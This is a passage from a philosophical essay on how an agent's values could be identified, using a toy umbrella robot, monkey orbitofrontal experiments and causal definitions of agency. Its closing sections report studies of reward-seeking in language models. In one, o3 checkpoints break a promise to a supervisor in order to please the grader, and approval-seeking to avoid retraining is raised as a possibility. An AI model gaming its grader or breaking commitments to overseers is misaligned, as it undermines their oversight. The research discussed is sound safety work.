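For a functionalist, this quantity resembles a desire because it combines with her beliefs to produce action. But people are usually pleased to get what they want, and she isn't. The quantity roughly fills the role of a desire, and there may be no further fact about whether it is one. This verdict isn't a moral one, but it leaves unclear what an AI that is supposed to serve her desires should do.

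For someone who takes a stance, whether a shoplifter's urge to steal counts as something she wants depends on the purpose. A shop detective will predict her movements best by supposing that she wants the goods. A doctor may do better by supposing that the urge interferes with what she wants. This approach works well unless the purpose is to help her get what she wants, because then we would have to know what she wants before we could apply it.

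On the third position, we can call the detective's urge a "desire" and still refuse to give her the goods. Our reason might be her regret or the harm to the shopkeeper, but not the role the urge plays. Ku would agree about the urge, having said that first-order desires matter little unless a person's own standards endorse them. But Ku's method also identifies those standards by their role in the brain, so the same question arises about them.

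## 2020 to 2026: values as the causes of choice

The fifth criterion says that the utility is the variable that causes the choice, as the shoplifter's urge causes her to take things whether or not it counts as a desire. The criterion has a philosophical background in Donald Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), which argued that a reason explains an action only if it causes the action. Suppose a man misses his mother and also needs a loan, and he phones her. Either reason would make sense of the call, but he may have phoned only because he needed the loan. In Davidson's view, that need is then his reason for phoning because it caused him to phone.

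Davidson later saw that causing the action isn't enough. He imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. The climber's desire caused the fall, but he didn't drop the man on purpose. A register could affect a robot's choice in a similarly irrelevant way, for example if a large number in it overheated a chip.

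### Setting the registers by hand

To find causes, an observer needs more than correlations. Suppose the umbrella robot copies the scores in r3 to a small screen. An observer could predict every choice from the screen, but changing the numbers on it would not change what the robot does. An intervention like this can distinguish a copy from a cause.

The table shows some interventions on the robot before any forecast arrives.

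| What we set by hand | Scores (umbrella, none) | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 6.6, 7 | no umbrella |
| r1, from 0.3 to 0.6 | 7.2, 4 | umbrella |
| r2, last payoff from 10 to 9 | 6.6, 6.3 | umbrella |
| r3, to 8 and 7 | 8, 7 | umbrella |
| The screen, to 8 and 7 | 6.6, 7 | no umbrella |

The credence, the payoffs and the scores all cause the choice, and so does the forecast table r5, which controls how the robot responds to a forecast. Causing the choice is therefore not enough to make a variable the utility.

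Combining interventions shows the order of the causes. Once we hold r3 fixed, changing r1 or r2 makes no difference, so both must work through r3. But we still can't tell whether r1 or r2 is the utility, since they are multiplied together. The interventions also don't rule out the rescaled reading, which doubles the odds of rain and halves the rain payoffs. For any probability p we write into r1, the rescaled scores are the original scores divided by 1 + p, so the same action scores highest.

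The choice also has causes further back than r2. An engineer may have entered the 0 for being caught in the rain because the robot's owner hates wet carpets. If the owner had tiled floors, r2 would hold a different number and the robot might choose differently. The owner's dislike has causes too. The criterion therefore needs a place to stop tracing causes, and the edge of the machine is a poor one because the robot could fetch its payoffs from a computer in another building.

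### Neurons that track value

Research on brains also began with correlations. In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) recorded from single neurons while monkeys chose between juices offered in varying amounts. The neurons were in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes. The monkeys' choices gave an exchange rate between the juices. For example, a monkey that takes one drop of grape juice as often as three drops of apple juice values grape three times as much per drop. The researchers could then test whether a neuron's firing varied with this value.

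The WashU laboratory's summary describes three groups of neurons. One tracks the value of an individual offer, another the value of the chosen juice, and the third which juice the monkey chose. In the umbrella robot, these would correspond to one of the scores in r3, the larger of the two scores, and the choice in r4.

In a follow-up, *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007) varied the alternatives. Harvard's *Transitivity the orbitofrontal cortex and neuroeconomics* (2007) explains the result with a restaurant menu, where some neurons respond to the steak in the same way whether the other dish is salmon or lobster. A brain that chose by comparing such signals would have consistent preferences among the three dishes.

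Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, passed electric current into the orbitofrontal cortex of rhesus monkeys in two experiments. A low current raised the value of individual offers, as measured by the monkeys' choices, and biased those choices in the direction the researchers had predicted. A high current made choices more variable. The low-current result is better evidence for a value signal, because disrupting almost any part of a decision process could make choices more variable. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, found that weak stimulation could also disrupt the comparison of offers without altering their values.

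These experiments don't show whether the neurons resemble r2 or r3. Each offer was a known amount of juice, so the score of an option and the value of its outcome were the same. Gambles could separate the two. If a monkey were offered a 50% chance of four drops, a neuron that tracks the outcome's value should respond as it does to four sure drops, whereas one that tracks the option's score should respond less.

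Rodent experiments have given mixed results on how much the orbitofrontal cortex matters for choice. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, switched off the inner part of the region in rats without affecting their choices, and had earlier found the same for the outer part. The inactivation did disrupt the same rats' behaviour in a task where each reward took more effort than the last, which showed that the method was working. But in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, switching off the outer part strongly disrupted choices. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that value signals also appear in several other regions, and that manipulating those regions changes decisions too. Padoa-Schioppa told WashU Medicine that the same circuit probably helps people choose a career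 or a spouse, but this extrapolates far beyond experiments on choices between two juices.

### Does the brain store values at all?

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, accept that the brain can work out values when it has to, but think it usually chooses in other ways. By "value" they mean a single number for how much a thing is worth, on a scale that covers juice, money and free time alike.

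An alternative is to learn which option to choose without learning what each option is worth. Hayden and Niv describe the actor-critic method from reinforcement learning, in which a critic predicts how well things will go overall and an actor becomes more likely to repeat an action when the result is better than predicted. If four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always chooses the third action, which is one of the two best, but its weights don't show that the fourth is just as good or that the second is better than the first.

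Hayden and Niv find signs that people can learn what to choose without comparing values. In a 2015 study by Palminteri and others, participants learned which of two options more often brought a reward, and which of two others less often brought a punishment. When they later had to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one. This choice makes no sense if they were comparing values, but it does make sense if they had simply learned to pick one option in each pair and avoid the other.

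Brain signals are also ambiguous. A more valuable juice attracts more attention and makes an animal act more vigorously, so a neuron that tracks attention or vigour will seem to track value. In a 1999 experiment by Tremblay and Schultz, neurons responded weakly to a juice when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse, which looks more like a preference than a value. Hayden and Niv proposed a stricter test. Values should add up, so neurons that encode value should respond to a new combination of two 0.05 ml offers as they do to a single 0.10 ml offer. As far as they knew, nobody had tried this.

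Supporters of stored values can answer some of these points. The menu experiment found neurons whose activity didn't depend on the alternative. Other neurons adjust to the range of values on offer, but *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that changing the range doesn't change monkeys' preferences, so some later step must correct for the adjustment. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes neurons that respond less to an odour once the animal has drunk its fill of the juice paired with it. These neurons must do more than identify the odour, since it hasn't changed, although a full animal may also pay it less attention. The stimulation results count against the idea that value signals are only by-products, like the numbers on the robot's screen.

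Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021) question the theory in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*. They point out that animals don't need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices between things whose value they have experienced directly. They describe an emerging view that the region instead represents the structure of a task, which the animal uses to predict outcomes. In the robot's terms, the region would then belong with the beliefs.

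Hayden and Niv's deepest objection would apply even if the neurons passed every test. To show that a neuron tracks value and not just preference, researchers would need a case in which the two differ. But they measure value through preferences, so they have no independent way to recognise one. Hayden and Niv call this the "neuroeconomic relativity problem". Stimulating the neurons doesn't solve it, because the researchers who did so inferred from the change in the monkeys' choices that the current had raised an offer's value.

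### Discovering Agents

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem by looking for the utility in the world that the agent acts on. They start from Dennett's idea that reasons move agents, and define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers now responded differently to prices. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change size if the pipe were wider.

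Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but ice makes it slip the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 for going left. If we move the cheese so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, and the mouse learns this, it will start going left. It will also start going left if the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips.

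So the mouse adapts both to the rule for where it ends up and to the rule for whether it finds cheese there. Kenton and colleagues call such rules mechanisms. They use two further tests to find out which variable the mouse cares about for its own sake:

- Cut the variable off from everything it affects, and let the agent know. If the policy still adapts to the variable's mechanism, the agent isn't using the variable only as a means. A mouse whose position no longer affected its chance of cheese would stop caring about the ice, so its position was only a means.
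- Cut the decision off from everything it affects. If the policy still changes, it isn't changing for the sake of any result.

The umbrella robot fails at the start. If we replace the fabric of its umbrella with netting, r2 still gives 8 for having an umbrella in the rain, so the robot keeps carrying it. By this definition the robot isn't an agent, even though it has a payoff table.

To let the robot adapt to how well its umbrella works, we can give it a register for k, the chance that the umbrella keeps the rain off, which it learns from experience. If a leaking umbrella is as bad as none, the payoff for carrying the umbrella in the rain becomes 8k. With a sound umbrella, k is 1, and after a rain forecast the robot takes the umbrella, because taking it scores 7.2 and leaving it scores 4. With k at 0.25, the payoff falls to 2 and the score for taking it falls to 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.6, so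 the robot leaves the umbrella at home.

To test whether the robot wants to stay dry only to avoid rust, we paint its casing so that water can't rust it, and let it learn this. If rust was all that mattered, going out in the rain without an umbrella is now worth 10, and the robot will always leave the umbrella at home, however well the umbrella works. If the robot still takes a sound umbrella and leaves a leaky one, it cares about staying dry for some other reason, perhaps for its own sake.

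This separates ends from means, which takes more than showing that a variable causes the choice. Unlike tests based on short descriptions, it works even if the robot's behaviour is too simple to compress or the rock's fit with the pipe is an accident, because it looks at how each responds to change.

But the answer is a condition in the world, "rust" or "dryness", not r2. The procedure identifies what the robot cares about, but not where, or whether, the robot stores that concern. It also doesn't give the amounts, so we can't use it to choose between the original payoffs and the rescaled ones.

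Kenton and colleagues also point out that the labels depend on which variables the observer includes. If the observer leaves out rust, the procedure will label dryness as the utility. They prove that the procedure finds the right labels under five assumptions, one of which is that agents maximise expected utility after every intervention. This assumption is a strong form of charity, and people often don't meet it. A commuter who keeps to an old route after a faster one opens may not have noticed the new route, or may not want to arrive sooner.

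This again raises the question of what to count as part of the agent. If someone turns a heater into a cooler, the existing thermostat won't adapt, but its designers would have built a different one if they had known. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat is not an agent alone but is one together with the process that created it. They say the same of most machines trained by reinforcement learning, whose policies no longer change after training. They regard this as an insight, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. But it is awkward for someone who wants to know the robot's own values, because the original robot has them only when we count its engineer as part of it.

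Even for a single machine, the result depends on how detailed the model is. In a detailed model of an actor-critic system, the procedure finds two agents. The actor's utility is the score it gets from the critic, and the critic's utility is how closely its scores match the actual reward. A coarser model of the same system shows a single agent. Both models are accurate, but they differ on which agent has the utility.

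### Measuring how goal-directed a policy is

A system may pursue a goal only roughly. *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, therefore measures how well a utility function predicts behaviour in a causal model. For a single decision with n options, the measure is

MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(d | s)] − log(1/n)

Here π_β is a model agent that chooses option d in situation s with a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). It chooses at random when β is 0 and nearly always chooses the best option when β is large. We pick the β that best predicts the real agent's choices, then subtract the score for guessing at random from the score for that prediction. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum with two options.

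For the umbrella robot, with one forecast before each outing, the results are:

| Utility function | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Original payoffs | 0.69 |
| Rescaled payoffs, with rescaled credences | 0.69 |
| Original payoffs with their signs reversed | 0.69 |
| 10 for taking the umbrella, 0 for leaving it | 0.05 |

The measure easily rules out the idea that the robot just likes umbrellas. But the reversed payoffs get the full score because β can be negative, so an agent that reliably gets the worst result scores as high as one that reliably gets the best. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such agents a negative score.

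The measure is also poor at separating ends from means. If the robot's choice affects rust only through getting wet, a theorem in the paper implies that the robot must score at least as high for wetness as for rust, even if it cares only about rust. In an experiment on a small grid, the researchers enlarged the set of squares that counted as the goal. The best policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted the policy better than the true utility function did.

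*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises both this definition and attempts to find goals in a model's internal states, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The paper proposes studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations with several agents. MacDermott and colleagues had already conceded that the score depends heavily on the chosen variables. For instance, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for aiming at its own actions. Two observers who agree on the variables will still get the same score, so this dependence doesn't make the measure subjective, but they can't use the mathematics to decide which variables to choose.

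### Language models

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, fits utility functions to the preferences that language models state when they choose between outcomes. More capable models had more coherent preferences. The researchers could also predict the fitted utilities from the models' internal activity.

Coherent choices don't require a stored utility, as the robot with the threshold of 1/3 shows. The predictions from internal activity show that the model contains information about the utilities, but the robot's screen also contains such information. The 2026 experiment on Gemma went further, because changing the activity changed which task the model chose. But the researchers adjusted the appeal of whole options, which is more like setting r3 than r2. To test r2, researchers would change how much the model values one outcome, then check whether each option becomes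 more attractive in proportion to the probability that it leads to that outcome.

Another approach is to change what a model believes. If we write a higher chance of rain into r1 and the robot takes its umbrella, we learn that it cares about rain. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to study reward-seeking, a model's tendency to do whatever it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers in training. Normally it rewards what the developers want, so a model that tries to do what the developers want behaves like one that tries to do what the grader rewards.

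To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and the users another, and in the other copy's documents these preferences were swapped. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how AI models behave, so the copies couldn't simply imitate a described behavior. If both copies follow the grader, each will use the style its documents attribute to the grader more than the other copy does.

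The researchers had to set the grader against another party. In early trials with one party at a time, a model that learned what European law required would infer that OpenAI's leadership wanted the same, so the researchers couldn't tell whose preferences it was trying to satisfy.

They checked the method on three models, each trained to please a different party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame incomplete training, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader.

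They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. On average over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader, while their choices in conflicts between other parties changed little. In another test, the documents instead set finishing the task against honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could then finish its task only by breaking the promise.

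| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

This is strong evidence that beliefs about the grader affect what the late version does, at least in tasks like these. By Kenton and colleagues' standard, its policy adapts to the mechanism of reward. But the experiment doesn't test whether the model seeks approval as an end or as a means. As Højmark and colleagues say, their definition covers both a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding retraining. A further experiment could also convince the model that the grader's scores no longer have any consequences. If the model then stopped following the grader, it probably sought approval only as a means.

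The experiment doesn't locate a utility variable inside the model either, and training on documents is a much less precise intervention than writing a number into a register. Højmark and colleagues cite more direct work by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5, in which pushing against the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. But that representation could be part of the model's picture of its situation, like the robot's credence in rain.

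### Ideals that have no effect

The causal criterion would ignore an ideal that doesn't affect what a person chooses. Suppose a man believes he ought to visit his father in a nursing home, but every Sunday he thinks about it, feels guilty and watches football instead. If we could find the variable for this ideal in his brain and raise it a little, he would feel guiltier and still watch football. The criterion would therefore identify his love of football as a value, but not the ideal, just as it would pick the unwilling addict's craving over his wish to abstain. Davidson accepted in a 1970 paper that people can judge one course to be better, all things considered, and still intentionally take another.

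One defence is that the intervention was too small. Lowering the robot's last payoff from 10 to 9.8 doesn't change its choice either, because leaving the umbrella still scores higher, by 6.86 to 6.6. The man might go if the ideal were much stronger, or if there were no match that day. His ideal is then a weak cause of his choices. This seems right for many neglected ideals, but many other things would also pass the test, such as his tiredness and his dislike of the nursing home's car park.

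Some ideals may have no influence at all. Suppose a fault disconnects r2 from r3, and the robot computes its scores from an old copy of the table. Changing r2 no longer changes what the robot does, so by the causal criterion the old copy holds the robot's utility. The engineer would say that r2 still holds the right payoffs and that the robot needs a repair. To agree with the engineer, we can't just count any variable that would control the choice if properly connected, because almost any register would control the choice if we wired it to r3. We also need to know which connections ought to be there.

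We can look at the engineer's plans for the robot, but there are no such plans for the man. An observer who calls his tiredness an obstacle to his values, rather than a sign of them, is making a normative assumption. An AI meant to help him would have to decide whether to offer him a better television or a lift to the nursing home, and the strength of each cause doesn't determine which he would have reason to want.
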